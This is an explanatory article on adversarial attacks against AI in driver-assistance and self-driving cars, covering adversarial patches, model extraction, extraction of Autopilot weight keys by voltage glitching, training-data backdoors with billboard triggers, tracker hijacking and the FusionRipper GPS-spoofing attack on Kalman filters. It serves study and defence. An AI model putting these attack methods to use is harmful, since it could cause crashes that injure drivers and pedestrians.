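# Adversarial design attacks on driver-assistance AI: how knowledge of the design is exploited, and the defences used

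## Driver-assistance AI and the attacker who knows its design

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) warns, brakes or steers while a human driver stays responsible for the car. Many such systems use AI models to turn camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the road ahead. An adversarial design attack uses knowledge of how engineers built the system to find and exploit a weakness in it. The phrase is not a standard research term. Researchers write about adversarial, evasion and poisoning attacks, and add "white-box", "grey-box" or "black-box" to say how much the attacker knows.

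Lane centring uses a camera to locate the lane and steers continuously to keep the car in the middle. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the speed to hold a set distance from the vehicle in front. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a forward collision is imminent. NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies*, the US road-safety regulator's guide for car buyers, distinguishes two forms of it: one adds force when the driver brakes too gently, and the other brakes when the driver does nothing. Traffic-sign recognition identifies speed limits and stop signs in the camera image and displays them or, in some cars, passes the speed limit to the speed control.

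SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives and must supervise throughout. The system's help ranges from warnings and momentary interventions to control of steering, speed or both. At Levels 3 to 5, the system drives while engaged, although at Level 3 the human must take over on request. The plain-language chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists emergency braking as a Level 0 feature, but the text of the standard leaves it outside the levels because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

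Much of the attack research uses software for fully self-driving cars, such as Baidu's open-source Apollo. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) deliberately covers all levels of automation together. This is reasonable for the processing, which is much alike at every level, but less reasonable for the consequences, because the driver of an assisted car may step in.

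### One camera frame, from lens to driver

A car following a van at 108 km/h travels 30 metres a second. If its camera records 30 frames a second, each frame shows the road from one metre further along than the last.

Light passes through the lens onto an image sensor, which converts it into a grid of numbers. Image-processing software corrects exposure, colour and lens distortion, and scales the image to the size the perception model accepts. This model, a neural network, computes a list of detections, such as a van inside a particular rectangle, with a confidence of 0.96, or lane lines along particular curves. Software then discards any detection whose confidence falls below a threshold. The model's computation is determined by millions of numbers called weights, which the developers set by training the model on labelled images.

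One frame is weak evidence, so a tracking module links detections over time. It predicts where the van should be in the next frame, compares this with where the perception model has placed it, and settles on a value in between. A common method is the Kalman filter, which in the simplest case follows the rule

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is the more reliable of the two. If the perception model misses the van in a single frame, the tracker carries it forward along its predicted path and the car does not react. This stored history is the system's short memory.

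Sensor fusion combines camera data with data from other sensors, chiefly radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. It comes before tracking in some designs and after it in others. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish early, mid and late fusion. In late fusion, each sensor's data is processed separately before the results are combined, which makes disagreements easy to spot. Early and mid fusion merge raw data or intermediate features before any such check, so a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the combined model of the road. Manufacturers also use different sets of sensors. Gupta and Passerone count 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar in Tesla's recent hardware, and at least ten cameras, a forward lidar and at least five radars in Mercedes-Benz's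 Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system.

The planning module receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds. It estimates where each will go over the next few seconds, then chooses a path and a speed. For adaptive cruise control, it may only have to keep the gap to the van. Control software turns the choice into throttle, steering and brake commands. Some newer systems replace most of this chain with an end-to-end driving model, a single trained model that turns sensor data directly into a path or control commands.

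The driver is the last safeguard, and has to notice a mistake and correct it. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warns that at speed there may be no time for this. It describes a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a car ran into an overturned truck on a motorway. Preliminary studies suggested that the camera software had mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed part of the picture, and that the radar's resolution was too low to place the truck in the car's lane. The driver may have relied on the system too much to take over in time. The crash was not caused by an attack, but camera, radar and driver all failed in the same situation, and an attacker who knows a system's design looks for ways to create such situations.

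### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make an AI model give a wrong output. In a demonstration at the JRC, researchers put a sticker on a stop sign. A human driver would still have read "stop", but a sign-recognition system classified it as an end-of-speed-limit sign.

The method adapts how developers train these models. For each weight, a training algorithm computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the model's error, then adjusts the weight to lower it. An attacker with a copy of the model can keep the weights fixed and run the same calculation on the image, changing each pixel slightly to raise the error. Each change has little effect, but an image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and all the changes push the output the same way. Let x be the original image, f the model and t the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker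 then looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = t.

Spam-filter researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples for simple linear classifiers by 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues used the calculus just described to find them for neural networks and other models. The weakness comes from the way the models learn, so a patch can't remove it as it could a programming error. The remedies that NIST considers most promising all reduce accuracy or increase computing time.

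On the road, an attacker seldom controls individual pixels. A printed pattern has to work as the car approaches and as the light and viewing angle change. Attackers therefore tend to give up on invisibility and use an adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern confined to a small area, which they optimise for its average effect over many simulated views. An attacker without a copy of the model can query it and study its outputs, or develop the attack on a surrogate model they can inspect and then use the attack on the target. These transfer attacks can work partly because different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories.

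### What the attacker knows

Design information is anything about how engineers built the system, including the model's architecture, source code, weights and training data, the sensor specifications, the thresholds, and the fallback rules for when a component fails. Even a single number can be valuable. For example, an attacker who knows how many frames a tracker will carry a missing object forward can work out how long a disturbance has to last.

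Security researchers grade an attacker's knowledge of a design on three levels, and for a car they must grade it separately for the AI model and for everything around it.

| | Knowledge of the AI model | Knowledge of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Everything: architecture, code, weights, training data | Everything: source code, hardware specifications, models, datasets |
| Grey-box | Part of it, such as the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data | Part of it, such as the code of some components |
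| Black-box | Only what goes in and what comes out | Only sensor input and the vehicle's response |

The two columns, knowledge of the model and knowledge of the system, vary independently. A researcher can download an open-source lane detector, optimise a pattern against it, and test the pattern on a car without knowing the rest of the car's software. Most published attacks assume this combination, which is white-box for the model and black-box for the system. A mechanic with the service documents might instead know the sensors and the fallback rules but not the model's weights.

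Knowing a system's design is also different from having access to it. The JRC brief notes that an attacker can deceive sign recognition without knowing the inner design, "simply" by getting into the car's computer system and monitoring what the AI components output. Such an attack is black-box, but breaking into the car's computers is a substantial requirement. White-box attacks rest on what NIST calls very strong assumptions, and researchers run them mainly to test how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. A white-box success is good evidence that a weakness exists, but how likely anyone is to exploit it on a public road depends on how hard the design information is to get.

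### Where the attacker stands

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify attacks by where the attacker interferes with the system. Outside attackers act without entering the car's electronics. They either change the road scene, with a patch on a truck's tailgate or false lines at a junction, or disturb a sensor directly, for instance by aiming a laser at it.

An attacker with access to the car's software while the car is driving can alter data before it reaches the model. In one such attack, malware adds a small disturbance to recorded camera images, so the disturbance does not have to survive printing, weather or distance.

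An attacker inside the training process tampers with the data or the model itself months earlier. The attacker often plants a backdoor, so that the finished model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. In an early case, the trigger was an image on a billboard, and the vehicle steered off the road when the image came into view.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues rank the position outside the vehicle as the easiest for an attacker to reach and the training process as the hardest. The ranking covers only access. An attacker outside the vehicle needs no password, but usually needs a good copy of the perception model and must make the attack work through the windscreen and camera lens, which malware bypasses. A compromised training process could affect a whole fleet, because manufacturers distribute updated models over the air.

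### From a wrong output to a wrong manoeuvre

A model-level success is a wrong output from the AI model, such as a missed van or a misread sign. A system-level success is wrong behaviour by the vehicle, such as a collision, a needless emergency stop or a drift out of the lane. Research papers long reported model-level success without showing that it would lead to a crash. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured outcomes such as collision rates, with tracking, planning and control running, and found that established attacks on object detectors often failed at the system level. The designers of those attacks had not accounted for physical facts about the car, such as how hard it can brake and where its sensors are.

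Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) review 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences in *SoK*. They map how a disturbed sensor leads to a physical consequence, using a graph in which every link has a condition. They grade an error by how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts, and how far it stands out from ordinary faults. The same modules can filter out an error or strengthen it, depending on how long it lasts. The tracker usually discards a false object that appears in only one frame. But if the object persists long enough to start a track, the tracker will fill in later gaps, and motion prediction can turn a false vehicle at medium distance into a forecast collision close ahead.

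In these attacks, the attacker learns an assumption that engineers built into the design and makes it false. The resulting error must then reach the vehicle's controls. For example, *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that uses a fixed camouflage pattern. As the viewing angle changes, the pattern affects the perception model differently, and the model's estimate of the object's position shifts a little further with each frame. Tracking software treats a smooth shift as movement, which is correct in ordinary traffic. The false movement passed through tracking, prediction and planning, and the vehicle abandoned overtaking or braked hard unnecessarily.

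An attack of this kind must cause an error in a particular direction and sustain it. In many published attacks, researchers instead provoke any error they can in the perception model and then observe what the vehicle does. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues judge the directed approach more effective, but say it requires deeper knowledge of the system, which attackers often lack.

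## How attackers obtain design information and how much it helps

The designs of some driver-assistance systems are public. Anyone can download the code and trained models of openpilot, a system from the American company comma.ai that runs on a device owners fit to ordinary cars. Baidu and the Autoware Foundation also publish their self-driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. For *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), researchers connected openpilot's control software to simulators of the road and of the driver's reactions, which outsiders could hardly do with a closed product. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues surveyed 21 attacks, of which nine involve Apollo and two involve openpilot, while only two involve production Teslas.

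For a closed system, published documents are the easiest source of design information to obtain. Owner's manuals show where the sensors sit and list conditions in which a feature may fail, such as glare or worn lane markings. Patents describe methods in more detail, although a company may patent a method and never use it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, assume an attacker who infers the likely architecture of a car's driving model from the car's make and model and public information. This is plausible, but in the stronger of their two settings the attacker also has the driving model's weights or a similar driving model. They suggest that knowing the car's make and model is enough to obtain the weights, but it only tells an attacker which weights to look for.

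Suppliers spread design information across companies. Tesla's first Autopilot computer, in 2014, used a Mobileye chip and a Bosch radar, and the next generation used Nvidia processors. One Nvidia chip was used in both Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz's infotainment system, so a weakness in its boot security concerned both manufacturers. Employees of suppliers and carmakers also know parts of the design, but there is little published evidence on insiders. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues mention an accomplice at the company only as a way to tamper with training data.

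### Taking the computer out of the car

Anyone who buys a car also gets an encrypted copy of its driving software. In December 2023, a team from the Technical University of Berlin showed that a determined owner could gain full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer through voltage glitching, which disturbs a chip's power supply so that it makes an error. According to the abstract of their talk, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they could extract arbitrary code and user data, including a key unique to each computer that identifies it to Tesla's servers.

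The team then attacked the next generation of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues report in *Glitching AP4* that mostly the same attack worked and that they found no new protection against it. They say an attacker can extract, among other things, the computer's identity key and the key that encrypts the AI models' weights. The root keys built into the chip seemed to be safe.

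The key that decrypts the model's weights matters most for adversarial attacks. Tesla sends the weights to the car encrypted, and the computer decrypts them only inside the protected memory of its AI processor. Someone with the key could in principle read the model and run it elsewhere, which would give them white-box access to what had been a black-box model. Kühnapfel and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the vulnerabilities that outsiders could now study, though they did not demonstrate one. Many cars run the same software version, so work on one computer could inform an attack on all of them until an update replaced the model.

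Attackers can also extract weights from hardware without breaking its encryption. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack called BarraCUDA, which recovered a neural network's weights from the electromagnetic emissions of a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for running AI models. The attackers needed physical access to the device, about ten days of measurements, and prior knowledge of the model's architecture. The Jetson Nano is also much simpler than a car's driving computer, so the result is a warning about this type of hardware but weak evidence about any particular car.

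### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction, in its usual sense, needs no access to the weights at all. The attacker sends the target model f a series of inputs x₁, x₂, … and records its outputs. They then train a surrogate model g to give the same outputs, adjusting its weights to reduce

L = Σ d(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)),

where d measures how far apart two outputs are. The surrogate need not share the target's architecture. Better versions of the attack choose each new query where the current surrogate is least certain, so that they need fewer of them.

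According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), extraction is easiest when the attacker queries the target with data similar to its training data, and hardest with no real data. Anyone interested in road cameras can get similar data from public collections of driving video.

A surrogate can be judged by its accuracy, the share of inputs for which it gives the right answer, or by its fidelity, the share for which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. If target and surrogate are each right on 90% of images, they may still disagree on as many as 20%, because they may err on different ones. Accuracy matters to a competitor who wants a working product, but an attacker needs fidelity, especially near the boundary between two answers, because an adversarial example works by pushing an input across that boundary. Copies tend to be weak there,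 and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that a surrogate can be usefully accurate and still miss the target's exact boundary.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attacks that copy what a model does from attacks that infer its internal design, such as its layers. An attacker who learns the architecture but not the weights knows what sort of surrogate to train. Neither attack reveals anything outside the model, such as the confidence thresholds, the tracker's rules for missing objects or the fallback behaviour.

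A car is hard to query because it has no public interface that accepts an image and returns a list of detections. Someone at the roadside sees only whether the car brakes or swerves, after the tracker and planner have smoothed the model's output. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) point out in *Crash Course* that even attacks described as black-box often require the attacker to own the target's recognition model in order to query it. In practice, the attacker needs the car's computer on a bench, and may then prefer to extract the model's weights directly.

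By watching a car from outside, an attacker can still learn how the whole system behaves, including how it responds to a particular object and how quickly it recovers from a disturbance. In Sun and colleagues' attack, a vehicle ahead of the target tracks it with a rear-facing camera and changes the displayed pattern according to how the target steers. The attacker never sees the model's output but can infer some of the same information from the steering.

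### When a surrogate is close enough

Many attackers would use a public model as the surrogate instead of querying the target. Whether this works depends on how similar the two models are, and results vary widely.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four end-to-end driving models. Their attack succeeded on all four when they had full access to the model's weights. They then tested the altered images made for each model on the other three. The attack carried over only partly within a family of three related models, and hardly at all between different architectures. *UniAda* (2026) also found weak transfer between end-to-end models for all three attack methods it compared.

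Sun and colleagues had much more success. They prepared patterns on one driving model and used them against two versions of another, over four simulated routes. Their compliance rate, which measures how fully the car follows the attacker's route, was 100% on every route for one version and between 79% and 100% for the other. The models differed in their later layers but used the same type of image-processing network. That similarity probably explains much of the success, though four routes is a small sample. The experiment better represents an attacker who has last year's version of the software than one who knows nothing about the target.

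Transfer also depends on what the attacker changes. *Challenger* (2025) generated difficult traffic scenes using one end-to-end model as the surrogate and found that they could make other models crash too. The scenes use awkward manoeuvres by other vehicles rather than pixel patterns fitted to one model's weights. Such scenes may be hard for any driver, so the result is better evidence of weaknesses the models share than of the value of knowing one of them.

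A surrogate can also be a waste of effort. Marchiori and colleagues cite evidence that simple changes to the input, made without any model's gradients, often outperform attacks transferred from a surrogate. Precise knowledge of a model may help very little if that model differs from the target. Results on production cars, where the attacker cannot check in advance how well the surrogate matches the target, are covered later.

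### What 21 attacks took for granted

The survey by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues gives the best count of what researchers assume attackers know. They searched three databases for work published between January 2017 and January 2024 and found 9,748 papers. Filtering by journal and conference, then by title and abstract, left 30. Following citations to and from those 30 brought the number to 50. They read all 50 papers and kept the 21 that described attacks on an AI model and reported what the vehicle did as a result. This excluded attacks that only disabled a sensor and attacks tested only on recorded images.

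In their table of 21 papers, 18 assume white-box knowledge of the AI model, and three of those also include a black-box version. But for the system as a whole, 18 assume black-box knowledge, two grey-box and one white-box.

These counts are less certain than they appear, because many papers do not state what the attacker knows and the reviewers had to infer it from the description of the method. Early on, the attacker's knowledge was among the categories they disagreed about most. In the text, they name four papers as using a black-box approach to the model, which does not correspond exactly to the table.

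Attackers can succeed without knowledge of the system, but having it helps them a lot. The survey can't show that system knowledge is unimportant, because it includes only attacks with a reported effect on the vehicle and so omits any that failed for lack of that knowledge. Wang and colleagues tested this directly in one of the 21 papers. They found that attacks on detectors often fail at the system level, and that taking the car's physical properties into account raised the success rate by about 70%.

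Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider attacks that need white-box access to the model less realistic on the road, unless the model leaks or the attacker has a surrogate that closely resembles it. The Berlin work makes a leak easier to imagine, but it also required skill that few people have.

### Should the design be secret?

Hiding a model's weights helps if attacks prepared on one model fail on another, because the attacker then needs the real weights. *Survey on Security Attacks in Connected and Autonomous Vehicular Systems* (2023) cites experiments in which white-box attacks worked on driving models but did not transfer between them, and it therefore recommends hiding each model's architecture and training settings. Marchiori and colleagues count proprietary designs and inaccessible training data among the main obstacles for a real attacker. Formal risk ratings for vehicles also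 treat secrecy as reducing risk, under the heading "knowledge of the item".

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that rely on keeping a design secret. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A key makes a good secret because it is short, can differ from one device to the next, and is quick to replace. The weights of a driving model have none of these advantages. Every customer receives a copy of them in the car, and the copies are identical in all cars with the same software version. Replacing them with substantially different weights means training a new model, which may share the old one's weaknesses.

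Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues warn against assuming that hiding information about a vehicle's system makes it more secure, because nearly all the attacks they reviewed did not use that information. The warning is sometimes useful, but it applies to the system and not to the model. By their own figures, hiding the model's weights would obstruct most of the published attacks. It seems fair to treat secrecy as a delay that increases the effort an attack requires, and to test the system as if attackers already had the hidden information.

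Secrecy also does harm, much of it to people with no interest in attacking anything. According to the CCC abstract, the protection that guards Autopilot's models from competitors also keeps outsiders from the camera recordings and sensor data that could help explain a crash. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend in Key Largo, Florida. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, in the lawsuit that followed, the company told the plaintiffs it did not have the record of what the car had detected. The plaintiffs brought in a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, and he found the record within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory. Tesla later said the data had been on its own servers all along.

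The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. The jury held the company 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that in February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as pending and includes the Chamber's July 2026 brief arguing that the verdict should be thrown out.

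Such access is getting harder to obtain. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data if the same accident happened today, and Kühnapfel and colleagues write that the opportunity for outside analysis is shrinking. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, September 2026) describes a fatal crash in Alabama for which Tesla's own data, with details redacted, showed that driver assistance was engaged.

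However, a manufacturer could give crash records to investigators without releasing the model weights, even if the same encryption protects both. A record of what a car detected before a collision is of little use to someone designing an adversarial patch. Independent testers are harder to accommodate, because to find out how a system holds up against a well-informed attacker, they need much of what that attacker would want, including the weights.

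## Weak assumptions in tracking, fusion and planning

The design of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system, is entirely public. The Swedish research institute RISE, Lund University and several engineering companies built it to show what a complete safety argument for an AI component looks like, and they published its code, trained models, training images and test results. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a Level 1 system that can only brake. It runs in a simulator, on country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

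Because the design is open, anyone can review it as an attacker would, by working out what must be true for each step to succeed and what the car would do if someone made that false. The developers did not consider attacks, which are excluded from the safety standard they followed (ISO 21448). The review below illustrates the approach, and the failures it describes are deduced from the design, not experimental results.

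### A design review of SMIRK

SMIRK's radar measures the distance to an object ahead and the speed at which the gap is closing. Software divides the distance by the speed to get the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object will change speed or direction. Once that time falls below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for pedestrians. At 70 km/h, a car reaches this threshold about 78 metres from a stationary object.

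If the network detects a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks the detection before the car brakes. The main part of the cage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error marks the supposed pedestrian as unlike the training data. A set of rules then checks that the detection makes physical sense, for instance that the pedestrian is not flying. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full force.

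SMIRK's response to a rejection depends on the version. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) assess an earlier version against an EU checklist and write that it will ask the driver to take over. The sequence in the 2022 paper has no handover, and a rejection only means that SMIRK does not brake.

| Step | What the design assumes | What happens if this is false |
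|---|---|---|
| Radar reports a collision less than 4 seconds away | The radar detects everyone in the car's path, and nobody changes speed or direction | Missed or late braking, because the camera model receives no image to check |
| Camera model looks for a pedestrian | Pedestrians stand upright and resemble the simulated figures in the training data; other objects do not | Missed braking for a person, or false braking for an object |
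| Autoencoder rejects unfamiliar images | Real pedestrians look familiar, and misleading objects do not | Missed braking or a forced handover; false braking if the misleading object looks familiar |
| Rules check for physical sense | A false pedestrian breaks a physical rule | False braking for anything physically plausible |
| The car brakes, or the driver takes over | Traffic behind can stop in time, and the driver is ready | A rear-end collision, or a takeover that comes too late |

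The camera model's assumption looks fragile. The developers trained it on three simulated adults, and the only other object in the training images was a cylinder, which appeared in 0.23% of them. When independent engineers tested the model on new figures and shapes, it produced 330 false positives within 80 metres. About half involved pyramids, and most of the rest were children whom the model had detected but outlined badly. A model trained with only one kind of non-pedestrian object has little basis for ruling out others, and the developers list the narrow range of such examples as a limitation.

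The safety cage rejected all the pyramids. It cut false positives from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, below the developers' limit of 0.1%. But it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the share of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian rose nearly 18-fold, from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still within the developers' limit of 7%.

They set the limits this way because they considered false braking the main hazard. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe failure, but a driver who sees the pedestrian can still brake. The driver can do nothing about sudden full braking, and the car behind may hit theirs. This reasoning is sound only if the driver is watching the road. For a driver who has come to rely on the system, as the one in the Taiwan crash may have, a missed pedestrian could easily be the greater hazard.

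The ranking also affects what an attacker could do. SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the camera model, the autoencoder and the rules all agree, so an attacker would have to defeat all four to cause false braking but only one to prevent braking. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it regardless of later images, because the design assumes that there is only one object on the road. If the autoencoder wrongly rejected a pedestrian in a single frame, SMIRK could therefore fail to brake for the rest of the encounter. The developers disabled the autoencoder for objects less than 10 metres away because it could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at that range, which removes the main check against false braking there.

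In all 25 simulated tests with a pedestrian, SMIRK began to brake in the first frame in which the radar reported less than four seconds to collision. It avoided 23 collisions, and in the other two tests the pedestrian started too close for the car to stop. SMIRK can react this quickly because it decides whether to brake from a single image, but this also makes it vulnerable to an error in one frame. Larger driving systems usually wait for consistent results across several frames, which makes a brief error much less useful to an attacker, unless the attacker understands how the system combines the frames.

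### Tracker hijacking

Because a detector sometimes misses real objects and sometimes reports false ones, a tracker counts the frames in which an object is detected and the frames in which it is missed. For a camera recording 30 frames a second, an earlier study recommends that the tracker start following a new object only after six frames with a detection (0.2 seconds) and drop an old one only after 60 frames without one (2 seconds).

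*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) points out that the obvious attack, a pattern that only hides a vehicle from the detector, must work in 60 consecutive frames before the tracker drops the vehicle. This would require a success rate above 98%, which no published attack had reached. Jia, Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to exploit the tracker's error correction.

Suppose the camera is following a van. In each frame, the tracker matches the van to the detected box that best overlaps its prediction. The attacker's pattern on the back of the van makes the detector suppress the true box and, in the same frame, produce a similar one slightly to the side. The shift is small enough for the tracker to match the false box to the van. A Kalman filter then updates the van's position and speed as if the van had moved sideways.

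The attack can now stop. In the next frame the detector locates the van correctly, but the tracker has predicted a position further to the side. If the detected and predicted boxes don't overlap enough, the tracker treats the real van as a new object. The old track keeps moving sideways for up to two seconds, although it no longer matches a real vehicle, and the real van has no track until the detector has found it in six frames.

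Jia and colleagues consider two uses. A pattern on a parked car could make it seem to pull out in front of the victim, which might then brake hard. A pattern on the vehicle ahead could make it seem to leave the lane, so that its real position goes untracked. The first seems more dangerous, because the false obstacle lasts two seconds, which gives the planner plenty of time to react. The untracked vehicle reappears after 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels six metres. That would matter mainly if the victim were following closely or the attack kept recurring.

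Jia and colleagues tested the method on 20 clips from a public collection of driving video, ten for each use, with a common detector (YOLOv3) and their own version of a standard tracker. On average, they had to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames. One frame was enough in 30% to 50% of cases at two ordinary settings of the Kalman filter. With three frames, the method succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the vehicle succeeded at most 25% of the time. Parked cars were easier targets than moving ones because they appear to drift away from the road when seen from a passing car, so a false movement towards the road produces a larger error.

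Changing the two counts did not help much, because the attack still needed only two or three frames with every combination. Keeping undetected objects for fewer frames would remove the false track sooner, but it would also remove real objects sooner. If the tracker kept them for only five frames, an attacker who simply hid a vehicle would need five successes in a row instead of 60.

These results apply to the tracker alone, not to a whole car. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real vehicle to any existing track. They altered recorded frames digitally, hand-picked the 20 clips from 100, used no radar, and had no vehicle that could respond. They also had full access to the detector and the tracking algorithm. The 2026 camouflage attack described earlier avoids some of these limits, since its effects reached the planner and changed how the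 vehicle drove.

The mechanism does not require a high level of automation. A car with adaptive cruise control also has to track the vehicle in front from frame to frame, and its driver has little time to work out why it has braked.

### FusionRipper: when one sensor takes over

The next attack concerns Level 4 vehicles, which drive without a human supervisor. Such a vehicle typically finds its position on a detailed map to within a few centimetres by combining satellite positioning (GPS), motion sensors, and a lidar system that matches laser scans against the map. An attacker can transmit false GPS signals, but engineers generally expected the other sensors to outweigh them. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this expectation on the positioning software from Baidu's Apollo.

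The software uses a Kalman filter, the method described earlier for trackers, and calculates the weight K from two uncertainties. Let x be the predicted position, P the variance of that prediction (a measure of its uncertainty), z the measurement, and R the variance of the measurement. For a single coordinate, the filter computes

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K × (z − x)

new P = (1 − K) × P.

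The more uncertain the filter's prediction, the larger P is and the further the estimate moves towards the measurement. Between measurements, the filter uses motion-sensor data to update the estimate, and P grows again.

An outlier test limits the damage from a bad reading. The filter discards a measurement if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.84,

a value that an honest reading should exceed only about one time in twenty. But P appears here too, so an unsure filter also tolerates larger disagreements.

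In an example with made-up numbers, the car's true sideways position and the filter's prediction are both 0. The GPS variance is 0.04 m², which corresponds to a typical error of 20 cm, and an attacker controls the GPS reading.

| | Confident filter | Unsure filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction, P | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Weight on the GPS reading, K | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| False GPS position | 0.4 m | 1.2 m |
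| Outlier test (limit 3.84) | 3.2, accepted | 3.6, accepted |
| New estimate | 0.08 m | 1.08 m |

The confident filter would have discarded the 1.2-metre reading, with a test value of 28.8. The unsure filter accepts it and ends up more than a metre off. A lidar reading then correctly places the car at 0, with a variance of 0.2. The estimate's variance has fallen to 0.036, so the test gives 1.08² / (0.036 + 0.2) = 4.9, and the filter discards the correct reading. Because the outlier test compares every measurement with the current estimate, it can reject the readings that would correct a wrong estimate.

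Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They found it by trying a wide range of false GPS positions on a four-minute recording from a real car in California. Combining sensors did help, since in 76% of the ten-second windows they examined, even the most effective false positions could not shift the estimate by the 0.9 metres needed to push a car off a local road. But in 14% of the windows the error grew exponentially and passed two metres, as the filter began to treat the lidar readings as outliers. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 cm.

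The difference came from ordinary noise. The take-over effect was most likely when uncertainty was high in both the filter and the lidar positioning. An attacker can't see or control either value. In FusionRipper, the attack the researchers designed, the attacker drives behind the target and transmits a small, constant GPS error. Most of the time little happens. When the car starts to drift in its lane, the attacker can tell that the filter is giving the GPS a lot of weight, and rapidly increases the error. The car steers to correct a deviation that does not exist and so moves in the opposite direction.

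In tests on six recordings of real drives, the attack was given up to two minutes. It pushed the estimate far enough to take the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points in every recording, and into the oncoming lane from at least 91.3%. On average it took about half a minute. Both stages were necessary for these success rates. On the Californian recording, the constant error alone succeeded from 14% of starting points and the growing error alone from 10%.

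These success rates are for the best attack settings in each recording, which the researchers found afterwards by trying them all. When they chose the settings on some recordings and tested them on another, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. Those figures better represent an attacker who has practised on other cars of the same model. However, five of the six recordings lacked the map that the lidar system needs, so the researchers assumed perfect lidar positions, which made the attack harder.

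In Shen and colleagues' simulator tests of the complete Apollo software, the car hit a barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. They did not attack a real car. They also tested two positioning filters from general robotics, which were so unstable that random false GPS positions pushed the estimated position off the road more than 95% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Baidu's filter. The attack's high success rate against these weaker filters therefore adds little evidence about other carmakers' software, which was not available to test.

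The attack needed little design information. Baidu had released the positioning software only in compiled form, so the researchers could run it but not read its source code. A working copy, the general theory of Kalman filters and time were enough. As Kerckhoffs's advice implies, keeping the code secret would not have hidden the weakness, because the weakness follows from a textbook method.

The direct threat to driver assistance is smaller because lane centring generally steers by the lane lines the camera detects, not by a map position. A false GPS signal would therefore not pull the car sideways in this way. Shen and colleagues suggest using camera-based lane detection to check the map position. They found that Apollo at the time used lane detection only to calibrate cameras, and that Autoware did not use it at all. But trackers in assisted cars use the same update rule, so they carry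 the same risk that a filter will discard the correct sensor.

### PlanFuzz: searching for needless stops

Researchers have paid much less attention to planning than to perception. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Junjie Shen, Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers published from 2017 to 2021. More than 86% of the AI components targeted in these papers were in perception, and none were in prediction or planning. One reason is that most industrial planners at the time followed rules written by programmers, and the gradient methods that produce adversarial examples don't work on such rules.

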